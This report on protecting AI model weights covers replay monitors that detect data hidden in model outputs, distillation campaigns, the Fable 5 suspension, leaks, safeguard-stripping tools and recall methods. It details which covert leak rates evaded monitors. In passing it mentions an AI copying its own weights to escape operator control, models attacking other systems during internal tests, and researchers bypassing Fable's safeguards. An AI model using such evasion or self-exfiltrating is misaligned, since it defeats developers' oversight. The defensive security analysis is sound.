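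A thief can hide data in these near-ties, since the replay server has to tolerate either token. To bound how much data can leak this way, Rinberg and colleagues count the tokens the server would accept at each position. If it would accept only one, the thief can't convey anything there. If it would accept two, the choice between them conveys at most one bit, whereas a free choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could convey almost 17. The resulting limit holds for any method of encoding.

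Rinberg and colleagues measured the maximum share of the information in outgoing traffic that a thief could use. They tested four open-weight models of 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the share was less than 0.5%, which slows a theft more than 200-fold. The system wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of legitimate tokens. A real thief could choose the prompts and might find some that produce more near-ties. The researchers leave open how much this would help.

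These gains don't simply multiply with those from compressing the text. Lossless compression preserves every token, including the ones the thief chose, so the hidden message survives. A developer therefore can't expect a tenfold reduction in traffic and a 200-fold reduction in usable space to make a theft take 2,000 times as long.

Rinberg and colleagues classify thefts by speed. A fast theft is over before anyone can intervene, for instance because 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the model file at once. An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, long enough for the developer's staff to notice and stop it. A slow theft takes months or years, by which time the model may have lost its value. Monitoring is meant to force thieves to go slowly if they want to avoid being caught.

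### Adding up weak evidence

Individual flags are hard to act on at a busy service. At roughly four bytes per token, 1,000 gigabytes of output a day is about 250 billion tokens. If the developer replayed all of them and wrongly flagged 0.01% of the legitimate ones, it would have about 25 million false flags a day. Rinberg and colleagues let each operator decide how to combine flags.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, propose a monitor that keeps a running score, starting at 1, and raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. A response raises the score if it contains mismatches that are more suspicious than usual for honest traffic, and otherwise lowers it slightly or leaves it unchanged. A mismatch counts as more suspicious when the two leading tokens were far from tied, since rounding is then an unlikely explanation.

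The monitor can run indefinitely with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. On honest traffic, the expected score never rises above its starting value of 1, so the chance that the score ever reaches the alarm threshold of 200 is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%. The other 0.5% allows for bad luck in the developer's measurement of honest traffic. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, model, hardware and software stay similar to those used for that measurement, so a developer that changes its software every week would have to keep repeating it.

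Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested two kinds of attacker on four models. The weaker attacker didn't know the seed and couldn't tell which changes would look innocent. The stronger one knew the seed, changed tokens only in near-ties, and leaked at three rates. For each setting, the researchers drew 1,000 streams of 250 responses from a pool of 250.

| Model | Weaker attacker: median responses before the alarm | Stronger attacker: streams with an alarm, from lowest to highest leak rate |
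|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0%, 45.9%, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0%, 0%, 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 5.6%, 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

The monitor caught the weaker attacker in every stream and never raised an alarm on honest traffic. A simpler rule, which raised the alarm at the first token that the classifier from Rinberg and colleagues rated dangerous, missed the weaker attacker every time and raised false alarms on nearly all the honest streams. This is a harsh test of the earlier work because Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, not Rinberg and colleagues, chose the alarm rule.

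Against the stronger attacker, the new monitor raised no alarm in six of the 12 settings. Harmless mismatches explain much of this. They affected only 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens, but 41% to 87% of responses contained at least one. The monitor did worst on the two models with the highest per-token mismatch rates. Both models send each token through a few of many specialized sub-networks, and tiny numerical differences may change which ones they use. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis because four models are too few to test it.

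The undetected leaks were slow. The fastest on Qwen3-30B-A3B carried about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate and 250 billion tokens a day, a thief would need nearly three years to leak a 1-terabyte file, or about two months if compression made the file 16 times smaller. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used only 125 responses per model to measure how often honest traffic looks suspicious, so they had to allow a wide margin for error. A large developer could measure it on millions of trusted responses and might then catch some of the leaks they missed, but it would not catch a thief whose changes match the honest pattern exactly.

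### When delay is as good as prevention

A slow theft can fail even if nobody notices it. A copy of a weight file is worth little to the thief until it is nearly complete. If the developer stops running the model on day 150 of a 200-day theft and removes its weights from the servers, the thief has three-quarters of the file and can't get the rest.

Instead of stealing a model, a thief who wants its abilities could wait for someone to publish an equally good one. AISI's security tests suggest a wait of four to seven months. If the theft would take longer than the wait, delaying this kind of thief is as good as stopping them. The theft in the 200-day example would take about six and a half months, which is roughly long enough, but stealing a compressed file would take only 12.5 days.

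The comparison is less reassuring if the stolen model keeps some of its value. If that value halved every six months, a model stolen over 200 days would still be worth about 47% of its starting value. For a model initially worth $1 billion to the thief, that would easily justify a $10 million operation. If the theft took three years, only about 2% of the value, or $16 million, would be left, and the longer operation would cost more.

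Some thieves would want a model's weights even if better models were available. A state might want to find weaknesses in a particular system while its rivals still depend on that system. If an AI system copied its own weights out to escape its operator's control, the copy could still be harmful even if better models existed elsewhere. In these cases, delay is useful mainly because it gives the operator time to detect and stop the leak.

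### Ways around the limit

A limit on outgoing data has to apply to the combined traffic of every server that holds the weights. If each of 10,000 servers could send 5 gigabytes a day, together they could send out a 1-terabyte file in about half an hour. A limit on each machine would therefore achieve little by itself. A developer with several data centers needs to add up the traffic from all of them, since a thief could take a different part of the file from each.

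A theft is harder to slow when a system has more customers. A commenter under Greenblatt's post imagined 128 bytes of a 0.64-terabyte file leaking in each customer session. The theft would take about 500 months at 10 million sessions a month, but only five months at a billion.

Limits on outgoing data protect small secrets less well than they protect model weights, which are much larger. A 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 30 responses at the fastest leak rate that went undetected on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor can't prevent such leaks. A leaked key could also expose the weights, because a thief who had copied an encrypted backup by another route would then need only the key.

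Replaying answers doesn't block the other routes that Rinberg and colleagues list, which include developers' own tools, backup systems and signals hidden in the timing of responses. Their analysis excludes physical theft. Replaying also doesn't stop distillation, in which the rival wants the answers themselves. Rinberg and colleagues recommend it as one of several defenses, alongside identity checks on customers and tight control of staff access.

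### What checking costs

Replaying an answer takes less computing time than writing it. The model has to write tokens one after another, but the replay server already has the complete text and can check every position in a single pass. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that chips process short texts three to five times faster this way. The server also needs to check only a sample of messages. If 1% of messages carried hidden data, 460 random checks would give a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and 12,460 would give the same chance of including at least 100. A service sending 1,000 gigabytes a day in 2-kilobyte messages would send 500 million messages a day, so the larger sample would be about 0.0025% of them.

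Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on running its models and replays 1% of its traffic at a quarter of the original cost. The extra computing would cost $2.5 million a year, or about $1.4 million over 200 days. A team with the $10 million annual budget of RAND's OC4 class would spend about $5.5 million in those 200 days to keep its access and finish the theft. On these invented figures, the ratio of the developer's cost to the attacker's is about 0.25, which is unusually favorable to the developer.

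The real ratio would be higher, because computing may be the smaller part of the developer's costs. The replay server must be protected from an intruder who has taken over the main servers. The logs must be complete and tamper-proof, which means securely storing customers' conversations. The thief must not be able to influence the seeds or predict which answers the server will check. Many companies speed up their models by having a smaller one draft the text, and the replay must account for this. Some methods of accepting the draft can give the thief more room to hide data.

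Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, published with the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, lists "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit outgoing data, among more than 100 security measures aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. When unusual traffic suggests that someone is moving weights out, Anthropic's systems can block it. The company expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very difficult to finish before being detected, even after breaking into much of its network. It also said that to introduce the controls it had to work out how data leaves its internal systems, which helped it detect and respond to other problems.

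Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, co-wrote both papers on replaying answers and the one on compressing them. Rinberg and colleagues thank Jacob Lagerros for insights from implementing their scheme in real-world settings, but they don't name a company that uses it. Anthropic's announcement describes limits on bandwidth but doesn't mention replaying answers. It also doesn't give the size of the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft from its servers would take.

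## Can a rival copy the ability without taking the weights?

Protecting a model's weights raises a rival's costs only up to the price of the cheapest substitute. A company that wants a model good at programming can steal one, train its own, imitate a competitor's, or wait for someone to publish one that is good enough.

Suppose a rival could imitate a model for $30 million or steal its weights for $2 million. If the developer's improved monitoring raises the cost of theft to $12.4 million, as in the earlier five-step example, the rival pays $10.4 million more. If the developer then raises the cost of theft to $100 million, the rival switches to imitation and pays only another $17.6 million.

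The most a rival would pay to steal the weights is higher when an imitation is a worse substitute. If an exact copy is worth $200 million to the rival and an imitation is worth $150 million, the rival would pay up to $80 million for a theft, because it saves the $30 million cost of imitation and gains $50 million of extra value.

Training a substitute from scratch also gets cheaper every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 in 2021, and that the computing power of AI chips per dollar doubled about every two years. According to Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012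 and 2023. If both trends continued, matching a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $62.5 million two years later.

To get that price, a rival would need to know the better methods, many of which leading developers keep secret. Pilz and colleagues also point out that the same progress lets the biggest spenders train still better models. The cheap substitute therefore usually matches an older model rather than the leaders' latest.

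### How distillation works

Distillation can produce a substitute much sooner. The rival collects answers from a stronger model (the teacher) to a large set of prompts, such as programming tasks. It discards the poor answers, sometimes using the teacher to grade them. It then trains its own model (the student) on the remaining prompts and answers, adjusting the student's weights to make the teacher's answers more probable, token by token. The rival can also have the student attempt new tasks, use the teacher to grade the attempts, and reinforce the better ones.

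Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Rivals often want the reasoning trace most, the working that a model writes before its final answer, because it contains the steps as well as the result.

The student has its own weights, often has a different size and design, and learns only from the answers the rival collected, so it is not a copy of the teacher. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026), a position paper, describes distillation as a "lossy projection" of the teacher's behavior. It criticizes the common assumption that a student that matches the teacher's score on the main test has kept the ability behind that score. A student might match its teacher on programming exercises and still be worse at noticing that a task makes no sense.

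### How much ability passes to the student

Public experiments on copying a model's ability without its weights are small, and their results vary greatly with the task. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on reasoning traces from three commercial models and tested it on two sets of mathematics problems.

| Training of the student | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | MATH (harder problems) |
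|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The traces raised the score on school arithmetic by around 50 points. On the harder problems, they raised scores only one to five points above those from training on questions and answers alone. The untrained student's scores are so low that some of the gain may come from learning how to set out an answer. Results from a model of this size are also weak evidence of what a large company could achieve with a strong model of its own.

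A stronger teacher model doesn't always help, either. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that distillation improved most student models. But on a few tasks, including spotting formal fallacies, it had little effect, and stronger teachers gave no consistent advantage.

Anthropic makes a stronger claim in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In its own research, distillation made student models much better at programming, reasoning and using software tools, with fewer exchanges than rivals had collected from Claude. Distilled models could also gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities from exchanges that barely touched on those subjects. The company gives no scores for these experiments and has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Its claim still deserves some weight, because it can test much larger student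 models than most academic groups can.

### The campaigns of 2026

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

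In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic added Alibaba to the companies it accused. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. By September, Anthropic's list of new campaigns covered seven companies, with totals for five. The daily averages below are calculated from those totals.

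| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

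If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million of Alibaba's exchanges came after the period described in the June letter. Bans had only a limited effect. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

These totals overstate the amount of training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as coming from their own models. They kept at least some of those exchanges for training, but may have used others only to answer customers. Several companies also used Claude for ordinary engineering work.

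As a rough estimate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $3 million if they averaged 2,000 tokens each at $10 per million tokens. At 20,000 tokens each, which is plausible for long programming tasks, they would have cost about $30 million. Stolen payment cards and shared subscriptions could reduce the bill.

Neither figure includes the cost of training the student model. Partial figures like these can be misleading. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek's widely quoted $5.6 million for a training run left out earlier research, and that analysts put the company's hardware spending at well over $500 million.

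The National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI went further than Anthropic in September. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names six companies and describes distillation as the core of the companies' development. The targets included models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic. But the list of models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1, so at least that part can only concern later versions. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) adds that the disclosures don't measure how much China's AI sector as a whole depends on distillation.

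The accused companies mostly kept quiet. None of the three accused in February had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. In June, Alibaba had not answered the state-run Global Times. The newspaper's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime. He called distillation a widely used technique and the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic's September list included SenseTime, for buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. China's commerce ministry denied the agencies' allegations and said the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*.

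The dispute over Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in July, shows how hard it is to prove distillation from outside. The White House accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. Ryan Greenblatt, who had proposed the cap on outgoing data, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. In *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), other researchers said that evidence of distillation was lacking, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Greenblatt's result suggests that text written by Claude was in K3's training data, but such text is also common on the web. The result can't show how much of K3's ability came from Claude.

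### What the defenses cost ordinary users

A distiller's requests can look much like a paying customer's, so most defenses also affect customers. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational, security-research and startup accounts, and it can demand proof of identity when it suspects resale or use from an unsupported country. Claude now summarizes its reasoning, so honest users see less of how it reached an answer. With the Fable 5.1 model, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from editing the earlier parts of a conversation that led to the model's reasoning, which could inconvenience software developers who had legitimate reasons to edit them.

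Anthropic's reports give no figure for how many honest customers it has blocked or delayed. The three agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, which could be worse for honest customers than being blocked or delayed. If a company wrongly suspected 0.1% of 10 million customers, 10,000 people would get worse answers without knowing why.

Summaries are also only a partial defense. *The Distillation Game* found that students trained on summaries learned less than those trained on full traces, but still improved noticeably. Rivals can also avoid the developer's checks by buying logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes this route as particularly hard to block.

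A rival blocked by one model's safeguards may switch to another model. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to distill Fable's cyber abilities, gave up because of that model's safeguards, and moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Anthropic doesn't control the safeguards on the other company's model.

### Stealing the know-how

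A rival could also steal the algorithmic insights behind a model, such as its design, ways of selecting training data, methods for improving it after training, and tricks for running it cheaply.

Weights can stay on a few guarded servers, but a method ends up in code, documents and people's memories because people have to know it to use it. A thief can take it by breaking into a computer or getting an employee to talk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to leading states.

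A cap on outgoing data would not stop a new training method from leaking, because a page describing one takes up about 3 kilobytes, a 300-millionth of a one-terabyte weight file. Some of the most valuable ideas are also among the simplest. Experts at the RAND workshop thought that the attention mechanism, which is central to current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

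The main defense is compartmentalization, meaning that each employee learns only what the job requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think developers can introduce the lower levels of protection now. The highest levels could involve shielded rooms, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. These measures would probably slow research more than comparable protection for weights, because they restrict everyday conversation among researchers. A developer could lose part of its lead as a result.

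A stolen method is less useful than stolen weights to a thief who wants quick results, because someone must first train a model with it. But a rival with chips, data and engineers may gain more from the method, since it can improve every model the rival trains afterward.

### How long is a lead worth protecting?

Containment can keep an ability from rivals only until published models catch up. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. AISI puts the gap at four to seven months for cyber tasks.

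Both estimates rest on tests, and a model that matches another on tests may be less reliable in real work. AISI's estimate also covers only one field. The lag would lengthen if the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing weights, or if better defenses against distillation slowed them. If a developer uses a model internally before releasing it, the lead begins earlier than comparisons of released models show.

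Taken at face value, the figures limit how much secrecy can be worth against a rival that only wants the ability. If exclusive use of a model is worth $100 million a month to its developer, a four-month lead is worth $400 million and a seven-month lead is worth $700 million. Three months into a four-month lead, secrecy can protect only the remaining $100 million.

A secure building lasts longer than one model's lead. In the earlier guess, security made up $6 billion of a $30 billion SL5 project, or $100 million a month over five years. That spending could pay off if the building always held a model ahead of the published ones and thieves would otherwise have taken each one immediately. If the chance of theft were 50%, the lead would have to be worth $200 million a month for the spending to break even.

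The case for guarding the weights is stronger when a model isn't for sale. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. A rival can't collect answers from such a model and may have no published equivalent to wait for, so theft could be the cheapest way to get its abilities. The SL5 Task Force is planning for developers in this position, which would use their best models mainly for their own research.

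An exact copy is also more useful to someone who has enough chips to run a large model but not to train one. It is more useful to an attacker looking for weaknesses in a particular system too, since an input that works against a distilled model may not work against the original. With the original's weights, attackers can test as many inputs as their chips allow, without the developer seeing any of them.

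## Can a model be called back once its weights are out?

A developer that sells access to a model can withdraw it within hours, because its customers never had the weights. Once outsiders have the weights, a recall requires all of them to cooperate. The developer also can't tell from one holder's deletion whether any others have deleted their copies.

In April 2025, OpenAI returned GPT-4o to its previous version after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not recall gpt-oss-120b this way, because it was an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) draw this comparison in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and conclude that there is no reliable way to stop people from using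 and sharing existing copies.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the company received an export-control order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

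The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputed the danger, saying that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. One of those models was Kimi K2.7, from a line of models whose weights Moonshot publishes. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but if it is right, the order withdrew an ability that people could still get from published weights, which no government can recall.

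The government lifted the order on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable on July 1. The order worked as a recall because one letter to one company ended all access to both models, and no customer could refuse to comply. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this the first time a government's intervention had suspended general access to a model.

Turning the model off cost Anthropic very little compared with the revenue it lost while the model was off. If Fable had been earning $100 million a month, the 18-day shutdown would have cost about $60 million, less whatever customers spent on Anthropic's other models instead. Anthropic said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, for whom the main harm was disruption. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* warned law firms that a team relying on a single model could lose it without notice and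 for an indefinite time.

Users still faced problems after the model came back. Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. Some users complained that Fable now refused basic biology questions. At first, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable. A restriction before launch would probably disrupt users less, since nobody has yet built their work around the model. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI for such a restriction on GPT-5.6, limiting it to vetted partners.

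Withdrawing a hosted model also doesn't retrieve what users have already obtained from it. The National reports that a Houthi weapons cell in Yemen used Claude to develop rocket guidance software, and that the Houthis built a simulation toolkit that worked offline. Anthropic could have closed every account involved without affecting the software. David Reis of Alice, an AI security company, told the newspaper that investigators lose track of such material once someone takes it offline.

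### LLaMA and later leaks

The best-known leak of model weights involved LLaMA, Meta's family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. On February 24, 2023, Meta offered the models only to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial license. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that a week later, users of the forum 4chan posted a link to the whole package. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file pass pieces of it on to one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. CyberScoop reported that the link spread quickly and that someone asked to have it added to one of Meta's own pages on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

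Meta responded with takedown notices, as Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) lets a copyright owner send a website such a notice to have infringing material removed. In a notice to GitHub dated March 20, more than two weeks after the leak, Meta (2023) named one repository, or project folder. A contractor acting for Meta had looked at a sample of the forks, the copies other users had made, and stated that most or all of the forks infringed too. GitHub then applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network.

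If that notice cost $1,000 to prepare, Meta paid about $2.50 for each repository. That is very cheap, but it only covered removal from one website. The notice did nothing about the BitTorrent link or the files already on people's disks. Anyone who knew where to look could still get LLaMA, though someone who searched only GitHub might have given up. Meta has since published newer Llama models itself, so we can't tell from this episode how long a persistent campaign might have kept the first one scarce.

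In 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in a 59.8-megabyte file shipped with an update. The leak included no model weights, but it tested the same legal remedy on a larger scale. Heise's *Claude Code Leak* reports that the code spread on GitHub within hours, before Anthropic could notice the mistake and delete the original.

Anthropic's takedown notice over the Claude Code leak named a repository and nearly 100 forks, but GitHub removed a network of about 8,100 repositories. Ars Technica reported that many of these were legitimate forks of code that Anthropic had deliberately made public. APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* reports that Anthropic later cut the request back to one repository and 96 forks. That was about 1.2% of what GitHub had removed. A broad notice takes its sender almost no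 extra effort, but people who did nothing wrong lose their work until someone corrects the mistake.

A one-terabyte file of model weights is about 17,000 times larger than the Claude Code file, which makes it harder to pass around. Fewer websites can host it, and casual users are less likely to keep a spare copy. This probably gives a developer a little more time, but it wouldn't prevent a determined group from copying the file among themselves.

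The public record contains no confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights as of early October 2026. Meta had already shared LLaMA with outsiders, so whoever leaked it probably didn't need to break into the company. The distillation campaigns against Claude copied its answers, and *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covers incidents in which models attacked other companies' systems during internal tests. Neither is the same as someone taking the weight file. But the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because the owner may not notice one and the thief has good reasons to keep quiet.

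### Altered copies

People who download a model often change it and publish the result, so a recall may have to cover thousands of different files. In May 2026, the Financial Times and Alice tested open models stripped of their developers' safeguards (The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*). The Financial Times used Heretic, a free program, to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered models responded to requests about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. The article gives no measure of how accurate or useful the responses were, so the tests are better evidence about the safeguards than about how dangerous the models are.

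Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created Heretic, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, and that users had downloaded these 13 million times, an average of about 3,700 downloads per model. These are his own figures, and downloads don't equal users or surviving copies, because one person or automated system may download a file many times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google called the problem a known technical challenge for all open models and said it tests its models rigorously before launch.

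AI companies have spent millions of dollars on safeguards, while ten minutes of a user's work at $100 an hour costs about $17. Even for a developer that spent only $1 million, the ratio is roughly 60,000 to 1. This compares the developer's total cost with the user's marginal cost, which excludes Weidmann's work developing the program because users now get it for free.

### Getting copies removed

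Takedown notices are the cheapest legal tool if nobody contests them. According to GitHub's *Guide to submitting a DMCA takedown notice*, a user who objects can file a counter notice. GitHub then restores the material within 10 to 14 days unless the owner reports having gone to court. The guide also notes that copyright generally doesn't protect facts, including data, so a user could argue that weights are just data. A developer might instead claim the weights as a trade secret, but that claim weakens as the file spreads.

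Going to court usually means asking for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. Because courts can punish people who disobey, an injunction is one of the few tools that can affect someone who already has the weights. It is most useful against a company with a known address and a business to lose, which a court could, for example, stop from selling a product based on stolen weights. An injunction can do little about an anonymous holder, or one in a country that ignores the order.

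A holder who publicly complies can still keep a private copy. If a lawsuit costs $200,000 and a spare disk costs $100, the developer spends 2,000 times as much trying to remove that copy as the holder spends keeping it. Suing 50 known holders would cost $10 million, and the developer would still have to take each one's word that no copy remained. The money may be well spent if only those 50 holders have enough chips to run the model, since the remaining copies would then be much less dangerous.

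A developer can also press hosting sites to remove copies. Removal makes a popular file harder for newcomers to find but doesn't affect anyone who has already downloaded it. The site also has to decide what counts as a violation and then look for violations. Casper and colleagues note that platforms struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found that Hugging Face listed more than 8,000 models under a search term for versions without safeguards. If each model took an hour to check and reviewers earned $50 an hour, checking them all would cost more than $400,000, and users could upload more in the meantime.

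Hosts don't always want to remove such material, either. GitHub told the Financial Times it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks. It allows source code that could be used to develop malware, because it considers such code valuable for education and security research.

AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports that the Heretic project deleted altered Llama models from every repository it controlled after Meta sent a legal notice asking it to. The project then opened a mirror on Codeberg, a hosting site in Germany, and started work on keeping its models available without depending on any single provider. Meta's next request may therefore be harder to enforce. The project also could not delete copies that other people had downloaded.

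### Recognizing a copy

A responder has to recognize a copy before trying to remove it. The cheapest method is to compare hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's entire contents. Identical files have the same hash, but changing one weight produces a completely different hash, so this method misses compressed or retrained versions. Digital signatures, which let a user check that a file matches the one its developer published, have the same limitation.

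A watermark can survive some changes to the model. A developer can train a model to respond in a distinctive way to certain inputs, or add a faint pattern of noise across its weights. Casper and colleagues describe an unsolved trade-off between making a watermark hard to remove and making it hard to notice. They also warn that watermarks added by the software that generates text are useless on an open model, because users can run different software. Even without a watermark, statistical tests can compare two sets of weights and estimate whether one model descends from the other.

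The main cost of identifying copies of a released model is examining a very large number of models. Responders can't examine a copy that its holder keeps private. Identifying a copy can provide evidence for a takedown or lawsuit, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the model.

Watermarks could be more useful for preventing a leak than for responding to one. If Meta had put a different mark in each researcher's copy of LLaMA, it might have been able to tell whose copy ended up on 4chan. The threat of being identified could deter some insiders and licensed users, though it would have little effect on a foreign intelligence agency.

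### Building in a way to recall the model

Some designs would let a developer keep part of its control after releasing a model's weights. With hardware locking, a model runs only on secure chips approved for it. If the lock held, a copy would be useless on other hardware, both to people who already had one and to anyone who got one later. But the developer has to add the lock before release, and a thief who took unlocked weights from the developer's servers would avoid it. Casper and colleagues think the need for specialized hardware could rule out smaller developers, and they expect the method to be useful only in niche cases at best.

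Another design encrypts the model so that it accepts only inputs the developer has encrypted. The developer could then recall the model by refusing to encrypt more inputs. But current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, and a model with a trillion parameters is more than 10,000 times larger.

A developer could also publish most of the model and keep the rest on its own servers. Users would need those servers to generate every token, so switching them off would disable the public part. The constant communication makes the model slower, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing part if it is small. Keeping more of the model private makes reconstruction harder but brings the arrangement closer to an ordinary hosted service. None of these designs is a full release of the weights, but Casper and colleagues suggest them as possible intermediate steps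 before one.

Developers can accept that they won't get the file back and try to make it less dangerous. One approach is to train a finished model to resist attempts to restore harmful abilities. Researchers who proposed such defenses have often reported that the defenses withstand thousands of examples of hostile retraining. When other teams attacked them, the best lasted only several hundred training steps, and many failed within dozens. The more durable ones tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues add that even thousands of steps of retraining might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, which would deter a curious user more than someone with a serious purpose.

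Removing dangerous material from the training data appears more promising for technical subjects such as biology. Prompting alone can't draw out knowledge that a model lacks, so the protection applies to everyone who holds the file. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, which would be under $1 million for a $100 million training run. The filter also discarded many harmless documents.

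Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data doesn't protect permanently, because a user can still retrain the model on the missing material or give it a textbook to read while it answers. One team found that its version of filtering didn't work on gpt-oss. Filtering is harder still for computer security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A developer also can't apply it to copies already in circulation.

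### The dispute over irreversible release

Some users have a reason to prefer a published model because nobody can recall it. A company with the weights on its own machines can't lose access the way Fable's customers did. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that the suspension gave other countries a strong reason to develop their own models or find less restrictive suppliers.

Published weights let outside researchers examine and change a model in ways that a hosted service doesn't permit. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's R1, which was close to the leading models and enabled independent safety research. They also count decentralization of power as a benefit of open models.

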